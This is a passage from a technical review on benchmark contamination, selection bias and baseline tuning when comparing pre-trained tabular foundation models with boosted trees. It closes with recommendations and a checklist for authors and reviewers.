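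Table size may also explain part of the gain from the curated tables. TabPFNv2 had been trained on tables of up to 2,048 rows, and the score rose as Garg and colleagues increased the limit to 20,000. They did not try to continue training on generated tables of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the 0.022 gain came from using real tables.

#### Two comparisons with different results

*TabDPT* reports a clearer advantage for real data. Its developers trained the same architecture separately on real tables and on tables from the original TabPFN's generator, with the same amount of compute. Training on real tables gave a lower test loss on OpenML-CC18 throughout, but only if the target column kept changing. When training always used each table's original target, the model began to overfit after about 50 passes through the data.

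The developers also fitted a formula for how the loss falls as the model and its corpus grow:

loss = A × P^(−0.42) + B × D^(−0.39) + E,

where P is the number of parameters, D is the number of table cells in the corpus, and A, B and E are constants. Doubling the corpus reduces the middle term by about 24%. Their largest corpus, with 2 billion cells, was nearly 40 times the size of the smallest, which reduces that term by about three quarters. But any real table that developers add for this gain might be a copy of a benchmark dataset.

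Türkmen and colleagues found the opposite order. They trained the same small model, nanoTabPFN, on 250,000 tables from each of 11 priors, two of which used real OpenML tables. Each table had at most 512 rows and 16 features. They then tested the 11 models on 16 classification datasets from TabArena. These are six of the priors:

| Prior | Mean AUC | Mean rank | Datasets won |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICL | 0.866 | 2.94 | 5 |
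| TabICL, mixed | 0.865 | 2.69 | 4 |
| TabForestPFN, forests | 0.855 | 5.50 | 4 |
| TabPFN, neural networks | 0.852 | 6.00 | 0 |
| Real tables, random targets | 0.844 | 7.31 | 0 |
| Real tables, original targets | 0.781 | 10.19 | 0 |

In the last row, the software always used the target that came with each table. As in *TabDPT*, pre-training on real tables worked much better when the targets changed, but here it still did worse than pre-training on tables from the best generators.

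The two results are not directly comparable. The TabDPT experiment used a larger model and tested only one generator, the oldest in common use. Türkmen and colleagues had few real datasets and cut each table down to a small size, which may have put real data at a disadvantage. They also removed near-copies of the test datasets from the real corpus. TabDPT's developers describe their test datasets as unseen, but any copies left in the real corpus would have helped only the model trained on real tables. Comparisons between real and generated training data can therefore have the same bias as comparisons between pre-trained models and boosted trees.

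### Choosing by benchmark score

Developers decide which graphs and formulas the generator draws, how many layers the network has and when to stop training. If they make these choices using TabArena scores and then report results on TabArena, the test labels have influenced the model even though none of the rows were in its pre-training corpus.

Choosing one of 10,000 configurations conveys at most log2(10,000) ≈ 13 bits of information, as much as 13 yes-or-no answers. That is far too little for a model to learn the 1,000 labels of credit-g, but enough to favour a configuration that did well on the test datasets by chance.

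Suppose developers save ten checkpoints, copies of the model's weights from different stages of training. All ten are exactly as good as tuned LightGBM, so each has an even chance of beating it on any dataset. The developers score the checkpoints on 40 test datasets and release the one with the most wins. On average, a checkpoint wins on 20 datasets, but the best of the ten wins on about 24.8. That gives it an apparent lead of 86 Elo points, almost as much as in the earlier example where a quarter of the datasets overlapped. On 40 new datasets, the same checkpoint would win on 20 on average.

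| Checkpoints compared | Average wins of the best, out of 40 | Win rate | Apparent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0 | 50.0% | 0 points |
| 2 | 21.8 | 54.5% | 31 points |
| 5 | 23.7 | 59.2% | 64 points |
| 10 | 24.8 | 62.1% | 86 points |
| 100 | 27.8 | 69.6% | 144 points |

These figures assume that the checkpoints' results are independent. Checkpoints from one training run tend to win and lose on the same datasets, so picking the best one inflates its win rate less. If all ten get the same result on 32 of the 40 datasets and differ only on the other eight, the best wins on about 22.1 and its apparent lead falls to 37 points. A larger benchmark also reduces the inflation. With 160 datasets and independent results, the best of ten equal checkpoints has a win rate of about 56% instead of 62%.

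Real checkpoints also differ in quality, so the one with the highest score is usually better as well as luckier. The benchmark score cannot show how much of its lead is luck.

#### Fitting the generator to the benchmark

Developers can also fit a generator to a benchmark's typical tables. Türkmen and colleagues varied the shape of the generated tables and got the best results with 10 features and 500 rows. Of the four shapes they tried, this one was closest to the median ratio of features to rows in their test datasets. It also had the most rows, which may be the real reason it worked best.

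A generator that matches the benchmark's tables will help users whose tables look similar, but it may not help a hospital with 200 patients and 5,000 gene measurements. *NVIDIA Kumo Tabular* acknowledges that gaps remain on grouped splits and very large tables, and calls for more research on how models generalise beyond their pre-training data.

### What recent developers used for validation

For *TabPFN-2.5*, Prior Labs scored roughly 100 trial models on its unnamed validation datasets. The models differed in about 50 settings, including settings of the generator. The company then used its previous model, TabPFNv2, to predict the scores of 10,000 other configurations from those results, and put its computing budget into the most promising ones. The corpus contained no real tables, but the generator's design depended on scores on datasets that outsiders cannot compare with TabArena.

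For TabPFN-3, Prior Labs added new kinds of graphs and formulas, along with spatial and temporal patterns. Some of these address known weaknesses of TabPFN-2.5, such as its poor results on rapidly oscillating data. The description of the changes does not name the datasets that guided them.

Prior Labs did account for earlier design choices on one benchmark, TALENT. It tested TabPFN-3 on 274 of the 300 datasets and left out the 26 that developers had used to design TabPFNv2 or TabICLv2. TabPFN-3 adapts TabICLv2's architecture, so it could inherit choices that suit those 26. But Prior Labs reports TabArena results for all 51 datasets, 39 of which are also in TALENT. If the 26 excluded datasets were a random sample of TALENT, about three of them would be in TabArena.

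#### Improving a generator without a benchmark

Peroni and colleagues adjusted a table generator without using real data. They searched for settings that produced tables on which TabPFNv2 did much worse than methods such as XGBoost and CatBoost. They measured the difference by subtracting the lowest loss among the other methods from TabPFNv2's loss, because some random tables are impossible for any method to predict and a high loss alone would not rule these out. They then trained TabPFNv2 further on tables with a large difference and repeated the search 30 times.

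They used real datasets for validation during training, but excluded these from both benchmarks, leaving 21 datasets from TabArena and 74 from TabPertNet, another collection of public tables. The mean normalised AUC rose from 0.903 to 0.930 on the TabArena datasets and from 0.748 to 0.817 on the TabPertNet ones. Part of the gain may come from longer training. They report 90,000 extra tables, but their settings (30 rounds of 3,000 steps, with 64 tables per step) imply about 5.8 million.

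Holding out validation datasets works only if they share no sources with the test datasets. The TabPertNet test datasets include at least four tables called "electricity" and five called "airlines", and the tables under each name are probably samples of the same data. If the validation datasets included another such sample, the two groups were not fully separate. Developers should therefore split a benchmark by source, keeping all versions of a dataset on the same side.

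### Treating task-specific methods the same way

Task-specific methods can benefit from selection too. When the developers of a boosted-tree library or a neural network choose default settings that work well across many public datasets, some of those datasets may later appear in a benchmark. *TabDPT* cites evidence from Holzmüller, Grinsztajn and Steinwart that even tree methods gain from tuning across datasets. Their 2024 paper on "pre-tuned" neural networks and boosted trees introduced RealMLP, the best task-specific method on the October leaderboard. To compare RealMLP fairly with a pre-trained model, an evaluator should check the development datasets of both against the benchmark.

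Tuning on the training rows of a single dataset, as TabArena does for every task-specific method, causes no bias because it doesn't use the test rows. Bias arises only when someone has used test scores to set the defaults or the search ranges.

The fairest comparison uses one fixed list of development datasets that shares no sources with the benchmark. Developers of the pre-trained model and evaluators of the task-specific methods make all their choices on that list, with a similar number of attempts. If a developer compares 100 versions of a pre-trained model, the evaluator should also choose LightGBM's default settings from 100 candidates on the same datasets. Nobody should look at the benchmark scores until both groups have finished.

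It is usually too late to do this for existing methods, but an evaluator can still correct for the choice of checkpoints and default settings. For each benchmark dataset, the evaluator picks the checkpoint that did best across the others and records only its result on the dataset left out. In the example with ten equal checkpoints, this brings the expected number of wins back to 20, because the left-out dataset has no influence on the choice. The same procedure works for LightGBM's default settings, and it requires no new fits if TabArena tries the same 200 alternatives on every dataset. The evaluator has to leave out all versions of a dataset together, and the procedure cannot correct for choices that developers made earlier, such as the design of the generator.

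Pre-trained models and task-specific methods should also get the same rows. Task-specific methods often set some training rows aside to choose their settings, while a pre-trained model can use all of them as labelled examples. TabDPT's accuracy on OpenML-CC18 was 88.4% with the validation rows and 87.4% without them. The neural network TabM, which TabDPT's developers tuned on those rows but did not refit with them, reached 87.8%, so TabDPT led only when it had the extra rows. TabArena reduces this problem by rotating which rows are used for validation.

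## Running and reporting the comparison when overlap remains

An evaluator may find that some benchmark datasets overlap with one model's training data. Only the developers could retrain the model without those datasets, and they rarely will. The evaluator can instead drop the datasets for every method, drop the model, mark the affected scores, or report results with and without the overlapping datasets, but a careless choice among these can distort the comparison more than the overlap did.

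### What each choice does to the result

In a hypothetical comparison on 40 datasets, a pre-trained model and tuned boosted trees both average 88% accuracy on the 30 datasets that were not in the model's pre-training corpus. The other ten datasets are harder. On these, the boosted trees average 72% and an untuned random forest averages 68%. The pre-trained model averages 76% because its corpus contained these ten datasets. Without that overlap, it would also have averaged 72%, and the gap between it and the boosted trees would be zero.

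| Treatment of the ten overlapping datasets | Pre-trained model | Boosted trees | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every score | 85.0% | 84.0% | +1.0 |
| Drop them for both methods | 88.0% | 88.0% | 0.0 |
| Leave out only the pre-trained model's scores | 88.0% | 84.0% | +4.0 |
| Replace only its scores with the random forest's | 83.0% | 84.0% | −1.0 |

Leaving out only the affected scores is the worst choice here, because the two averages then cover different datasets and the pre-trained model's average excludes the hard ones. Replacing those scores with a random forest's penalises the model instead. *Beyond IID* and *TabBioMed* both fill in missing results this way, for example when a run exceeded the memory limit. That is reasonable when a model cannot process a table, but a model with overlap could have produced a legitimate score if its developers had left the dataset out of its corpus.

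Dropping the overlapping datasets for every method keeps the comparison on equal terms, but the conclusion then covers only the datasets that remain. These may be unusual, since popular datasets are the most likely to be in a pre-training corpus. The evaluator also has to drop more datasets as models are added, because a dataset must be excluded if even one model was trained on it. With the 22 forecasting models that Meyer and colleagues traced, only about 24 of the 401 datasets would remain. The evaluator can keep more datasets by choosing the exclusions separately for each claim. For example, a comparison between one pre-trained model and LightGBM only has to exclude the datasets in that model's corpus.

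Dropping the model makes sense if overlap covers most of the benchmark, as Arazi and colleagues judged for CM2. But it removes a competitor that might have won on clean data, so the remaining leader can look stronger than it is. It also changes the other methods' Elo ratings.

Marking the affected scores, for instance with an asterisk, keeps all the results and lets readers do their own calculations. But the average at the bottom of the table still includes the marked scores, so the headline gap in the example stays at one point.

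The best default is to report results both with and without the overlapping datasets. If the same method wins either way, the reader does not have to decide how much leakage there was. If the results differ, the cause may be leakage or the change in the mix of datasets. The evaluator should choose the headline figure before seeing any scores, to avoid picking the more flattering one.

### TabBioMed with and without 15 tasks

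TabBioMed (November 2026) shows how hard it is to separate those two causes. It ranks 21 models on all 94 tasks, then again on the 79 left after removing the 15 that share a source with some model's training data.

They compared the rankings using Kendall's coefficient, which considers every pair of models. The two rankings either agree or disagree about which model in a pair is better. With C agreements, D disagreements and no ties, the coefficient is

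τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Kendall's τ is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The rankings A, B, C and A, C, B agree on two pairs and disagree on one, so τ = (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33.

The 21 models form 210 pairs. By mean rank (a model's average place across the tasks), the coefficient was 0.883, so about 12 pairs were reversed. By Elo, it was 0.924, so about eight pairs were reversed. Four of the top five models stayed in the top five on both measures, and no model moved more than three and a half places.

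#### Why the affected models rose

TabDPT and iLTM both ranked higher after the overlapping tasks were removed, whereas they should have ranked lower if overlap had inflated their results. TabDPT, which overlapped with only one task, rose from fifth to joint first by mean rank and from sixth to fourth by Elo. iLTM rose from seventh to sixth on both measures, although the exclusion removed all 11 tasks that shared a source with its training data.

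Leakage cannot explain these rises, so the change in the mix of tasks probably does. Judging by their names, ten of the 15 excluded tasks come from the group of 22 clinical tasks. None comes from the group of ten single-cell tasks, where iLTM had the highest Elo rating. The exclusion therefore gave more weight to the single-cell tasks, iLTM's best group.

Four of the 15 tasks overlap only with HyperFast, which is not among the 21 ranked models because it handles only classification. Excluding the other 11 would have been enough for this ranking.

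#### The missing control

*TabBioMed* does not compare these results with the effect of dropping 15 random tasks. Without that control, readers can't tell whether 12 reversed pairs are many or few, since dropping any 15 tasks would reorder some models.

A rough calculation suggests that chance alone could reverse several pairs. The mean ranks of the seven best models run from 8.01 to 8.65, so neighbours are about 0.1 apart. Suppose each model's rank varies from task to task with a standard deviation of 5, independently of the others. Dropping 15 random tasks then changes the gap between two models' mean ranks by about

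5 × √2 × √(1/79 − 1/94) ≈ 0.32.

That is three times the distance between neighbours, so two neighbouring models would swap places more than a third of the time.

To run the control, the evaluator would drop 15 random tasks, recompute the ranking and count the reversed pairs, then repeat this a thousand times. Recording how far iLTM moves each time would also be useful. Ideally, the random tasks would match the 15 overlapping ones in field and be similar in size.

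The closest substitute in the paper is a test in which the researchers removed one group of related tasks at a time, such as the 12 tasks based on the same people's genomes. They did this for 19 groups of two to 12 tasks. The coefficient averaged 0.962 (about four reversed pairs) and was never below 0.905 (about ten), so eight reversed pairs by Elo after removing 15 tasks is unremarkable.

The comparison could still have missed a moderate amount of leakage. On the same assumptions, dropping 15 random tasks would typically change iLTM's mean rank by about 0.22. If overlap had improved iLTM's rank by b places on each of the 11 tasks where it had overlap, its mean rank over all 94 tasks would be better by 11b/94, or about 0.12b. For the removal of this advantage to change the mean rank by twice the typical random amount, b would have to be nearly four places out of 21.

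For a claim about just two models, a simpler check is to count any win on an overlapping task as a loss. Real-TabPFN-2.5 beat TabDPT on 58.5% of the 94 tasks, which is 55 wins if there were no ties. Only one of the tasks overlaps with Real-TabPFN-2.5's training data. Even if Real-TabPFN-2.5 won that task only because of leakage, counting it as a loss would leave 54 wins, or 57.4%.

Some of the researchers also developed iLTM and HyperFast, and they disclose this. Those two models have the most overlaps in the audit.

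### Three overlapping credit datasets

*Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* compares 33 methods on 14 datasets for predicting whether borrowers will default. It reports three overlaps between these datasets and the models' published training lists. TabDPT's corpus includes 16,714 of the 150,000 rows in the GMSC dataset and 13,272 of the 30,000 rows in a table of Taiwanese credit-card customers. Real-TabPFN's corpus includes all 233,154 rows of the Vehicle Loan dataset.

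TabDPT ranked no higher on its two overlapping datasets than on the other 12, with average ranks of 13.0 and 12.5 among the 33 methods. Its lead in AUC over the average method was also smaller on the overlapping datasets, at 0.0065 against 0.0157. Two datasets are very little evidence, though, and TabDPT's rank differed widely between them, at 21st on GMSC and fifth on the Taiwanese table.

The Real-TabPFN result is more informative because Real-TabPFN and TabPFNv2 are the same model with and without the extra training on real tables. On Vehicle Loan, Real-TabPFN had an AUC of 0.6277 and TabPFNv2 had 0.6279. The differences on the other 13 datasets ranged from −0.0017 to +0.0013, so there is no sign of an advantage on Vehicle Loan. An AUC of 0.63 is low enough that remembered labels could have raised it a lot.

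If each of Real-TabPFN's roughly 280 passes through the Vehicle Loan table used 20,000 rows, a given row appeared only about 24 times. The review found no advantage from the overlaps but could not rule one out.

### Why forecasting shows larger effects

These results differ from those in forecasting, where pre-trained models had errors 32% to 65% lower than their rivals' on overlapping datasets, partly because the figures measure different things. The forecasting figures cover only the overlapping datasets, while TabBioMed's coefficient describes a whole ranking in which no ranked model has overlap on more than 11 of the 94 tasks. Rankings also count a win on a task the same whether the error is 1% or 65% lower.

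A forecasting model trains on the benchmark's own task, predicting the next values of a series, whereas TabDPT trains to predict a target column that keeps changing. TabDPT's copies of the two credit datasets were also incomplete.

At test time, a tabular model usually receives most or all of the labelled training rows. Those rows already show how the columns relate to the target, so remembering the table from pre-training adds little. A forecasting model receives a short window of recent values, so remembering the series helps it more.

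This doesn't make tables safe in general, because a large model that trained many times on the benchmark's own target might gain much more. The effects in forecasting also aren't always large, as the rainfall study of Chronos showed.

### Testing on new or private data

Excluding overlapping data from the comparison after pre-training works only if the evaluator knows about the overlap. Results on data that cannot have been in the pre-training corpus are better evidence, but such data are hard to find and can have other problems.

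To test on tables published after training, the evaluator needs to know when the training data were collected, including the data for any language model inside the system. A test table's upload date is not enough, because the table may be an old survey posted under a new name. Newer data can also be easier or harder to predict, as the rainfall study found. The evaluator should therefore run the task-specific methods on the same new tables and compare the gaps between methods, rather than compare the pre-trained model's new scores with its old ones.

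Private tables avoid the problem of old copies on the web. The credit-risk review includes seven proprietary datasets, two on default and five on the share of a loan lost after default. TabPFN-3 beat CatBoost on six of the seven, and on 13 of the 14 public datasets. Since TabPFN-3 learned only from generated tables, its lead should not vanish on private data. The same comparison would be more informative for a commercial model with undisclosed training data. But outsiders cannot repeat a test on private tables, so a paper needs public results too.

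Testing a hosted model on a private table can also compromise the table's privacy, because the evaluator has to send the service the labelled training rows and the feature columns of the test rows, but not the test labels. The provider's terms are worth checking first, since they may allow it to train on submitted data.

Hyndman recommends testing forecasting models on one's own data with a rolling origin, which means moving the cut-off date forward step by step and forecasting the period after each cut-off. Even if the data are private, the test period must begin after the model's training data end, because related series in the training data can leak information about shared events.

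#### Maintained benchmarks

BeyondArena has 142 datasets and runs on TabArena's open-source software. It publishes a Python notebook for each dataset with the code that processes and splits the data, which makes it easier to search a pre-training corpus for copies.

A new benchmark can reuse existing data, as BeyondArena does by drawing partly on 21 earlier benchmark studies. At least one of four curators reviewed each selected dataset, and two or more reviewed 51% of them. Those reviews make the tasks more realistic but do not show which models have already trained on the data. TabDPT is one of the three pre-trained models in the BeyondArena comparison, although 15 tables in its corpus overlap with TabArena or BeyondArena.

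BeyondArena is useful for this comparison mainly because of its harder tasks, on which it also tunes the task-specific methods. Pre-trained models led on small and ordinary tables, but boosted trees and task-specific neural networks led on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows. The second result goes against the interests of Prior Labs, one of the institutions behind the benchmark.

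TabArena hosts the leaderboard and the BeyondArena datasets on Hugging Face and continues to update them. Future models may train on these public data. The maintainers can respond by adding datasets and rechecking old ones for each new model, but a rating then applies only to one version of the benchmark, so every paper should name the version it used.

### Retiring a benchmark

If overlap affects most current models, there may be no clean subset left to report. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI released in August 2024 as a set of programming tasks for AI agents, reached that point within 18 months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

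Overlap was not the only problem. The Chinese edition of the post, OpenAI's *为何 SWE-bench Verified 已无法衡量前沿编程能力* (2026), reports that the company audited the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of these, or at least 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that rejected correct solutions. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and it was unclear whether the models or the tasks were limiting it.

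In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of the tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, were also broken. Moving to a new benchmark therefore requires a new audit. Ganhotra's *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (2026) proposes requiring an audit trail for every leaderboard, including the audit results, any hidden requirements that the tests assume, checks for leakage, and a second score on any cleaner subset.

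Researchers can still use a contaminated tabular benchmark to compare boosted trees with one another, since those methods are not pre-trained. They would exclude it only from comparisons that involve pre-trained models.

### Weakly tuned baselines

A comparison can favour the pre-trained model even when none of the datasets were used in pre-training. Hyndman, citing a critique by Christoph Bergmeir, warns that papers on forecasting models routinely use poorly tuned versions of classical methods, or versions without their usual ensembling, and then claim to beat them. Weak baselines can bias the comparison more than overlap does because they affect every dataset. If poor tuning lowers the trees' accuracy by half a point on all 94 tasks, it widens the average gap about as much as a 4.3-point gain from leakage on 11 of them.

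*TabBioMed* shows how much task-specific methods depend on tuning. The table gives the share of tasks on which the tuned version outperformed the default on the test data.

| Method | Tuned version better |
|---|---|
| XGBoost | 84.0% |
| LightGBM | 74.5% |
| CatBoost | 63.4% |
| TabDPT | 51.1% |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 42.5% |

Comparing every method at its default settings would put boosted trees at a disadvantage. Equal tuning budgets can still leave a difference in training data. For its larger datasets, TabBioMed normally uses 70% of the rows for training, 15% for validation and 15% for testing. After tuning, TabPFN-2.5 and TabDPT receive both the training and validation rows as labelled examples, while the boosted trees fit only on the training rows and use the validation rows to decide when to stop. The in-context models therefore get 21% more labelled rows than the trees fit on. An evaluator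 could remove this difference by refitting the trees on all the labelled rows with the chosen number of trees, or by averaging models fitted on different parts of those rows, as TabArena does.

The credit-risk review tried 20 configurations per method on a single validation split, whereas TabArena used 200 random configurations with eight-fold validation. TabPFN-3 led CatBoost by 0.764 to 0.750 in average AUC on the default datasets. More tuning might have closed part of that gap.

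### The re-audit's seven recommendations

Gorla and Puduppully end *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* with seven recommendations. They wrote them for language models that read tables, but most apply more widely:

1. Report results against a majority-class baseline and the unmodified base model, and add a measure such as Cohen's kappa, which adjusts accuracy for agreement by chance. On one dataset about Uber trips, Tabula-8B's accuracy was 8.7 points below the majority-class baseline but its kappa was 0.17, so it had learned something that accuracy alone would hide.
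2. Report each type of task separately, so that one type cannot carry the average as the quartile tasks did for Tabula-8B.
3. Release the evaluation code, the raw predictions and the baseline implementations.
4. Look for overlap beyond matching rows, and state the method and the share of the corpus searched. Treat widely copied data, such as share prices and Kaggle competitions, as contaminated unless there is evidence to the contrary, and generally leave them out of benchmarks.
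5. Check that each task really requires learning from a table, and isn't solvable by recalling facts or reading the answer off another column.
6. Include a model trained to follow instructions but not on tables.
7. As a reviewer or user, expect all of this as standard, and be suspicious of near-perfect scores on common datasets.

If evaluators applied the fourth recommendation literally, they would exclude sources such as Kaggle, which BeyondArena draws on, and shrink an already small pool of good datasets. Reporting results with and without those sources would lose less information. For tabular foundation models, the best equivalent of the sixth recommendation is a version of the same model trained only on generated tables, as TabPFN-2.5 is for Real-TabPFN-2.5.

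### Checklist

For authors, before running the comparison:

- Fix the datasets, the measures and the rule for handling overlap before seeing any test scores.
- Record the exact release of each pre-trained model, its training and validation data, and the source of each fact. Include any language model or other pre-trained component.
- Search every available corpus for each evaluation dataset, including other versions, subsamples and tables from the same source. State what counted as a match and how much of the corpus the search covered.
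- Give the task-specific methods a serious tuning budget, ensembling where it is standard, and the same labelled rows as the pre-trained models.

For authors, in the paper:

- Print a table of datasets against models that separates "overlap found", "none found" and "could not check".
- If tuning chose between several sets of weights, say which set produced each score. TabBioMed's tuning of Real-TabPFN-2.5, for example, could choose weights that had never seen real tables.
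- Report each main comparison on all datasets and on those without known overlap, with every method on the same datasets, and give the number of datasets each time.
- Compare the effect of removing the overlapping datasets with the effect of removing random sets of the same size and a similar kind.
- Calculate how large the average bonus on the overlapping datasets would have to be to explain the lead.
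- Add results on private or newly collected data if possible, and name the version of any public benchmark.
- Release the code, the settings tried and the predictions for individual rows.

For reviewers:

- Check that the headline average covers the same datasets for every method, and look for gaps that the authors filled with substitute scores.
- Compare the baselines' scores with published results for tuned versions on the same benchmark and splits. A large shortfall suggests weak tuning.
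- Treat "none found" as weak evidence if the authors searched only part of a corpus.
- Ask for an explanation of any near-perfect score that tuned boosted trees do not match.
- Accept "best on these datasets" more readily than "best on new tables", which requires evidence from data the model cannot have seen.
- Don't mark authors down for finding overlap in their own model. A missing record deserves more criticism than an overlap the authors have reported.
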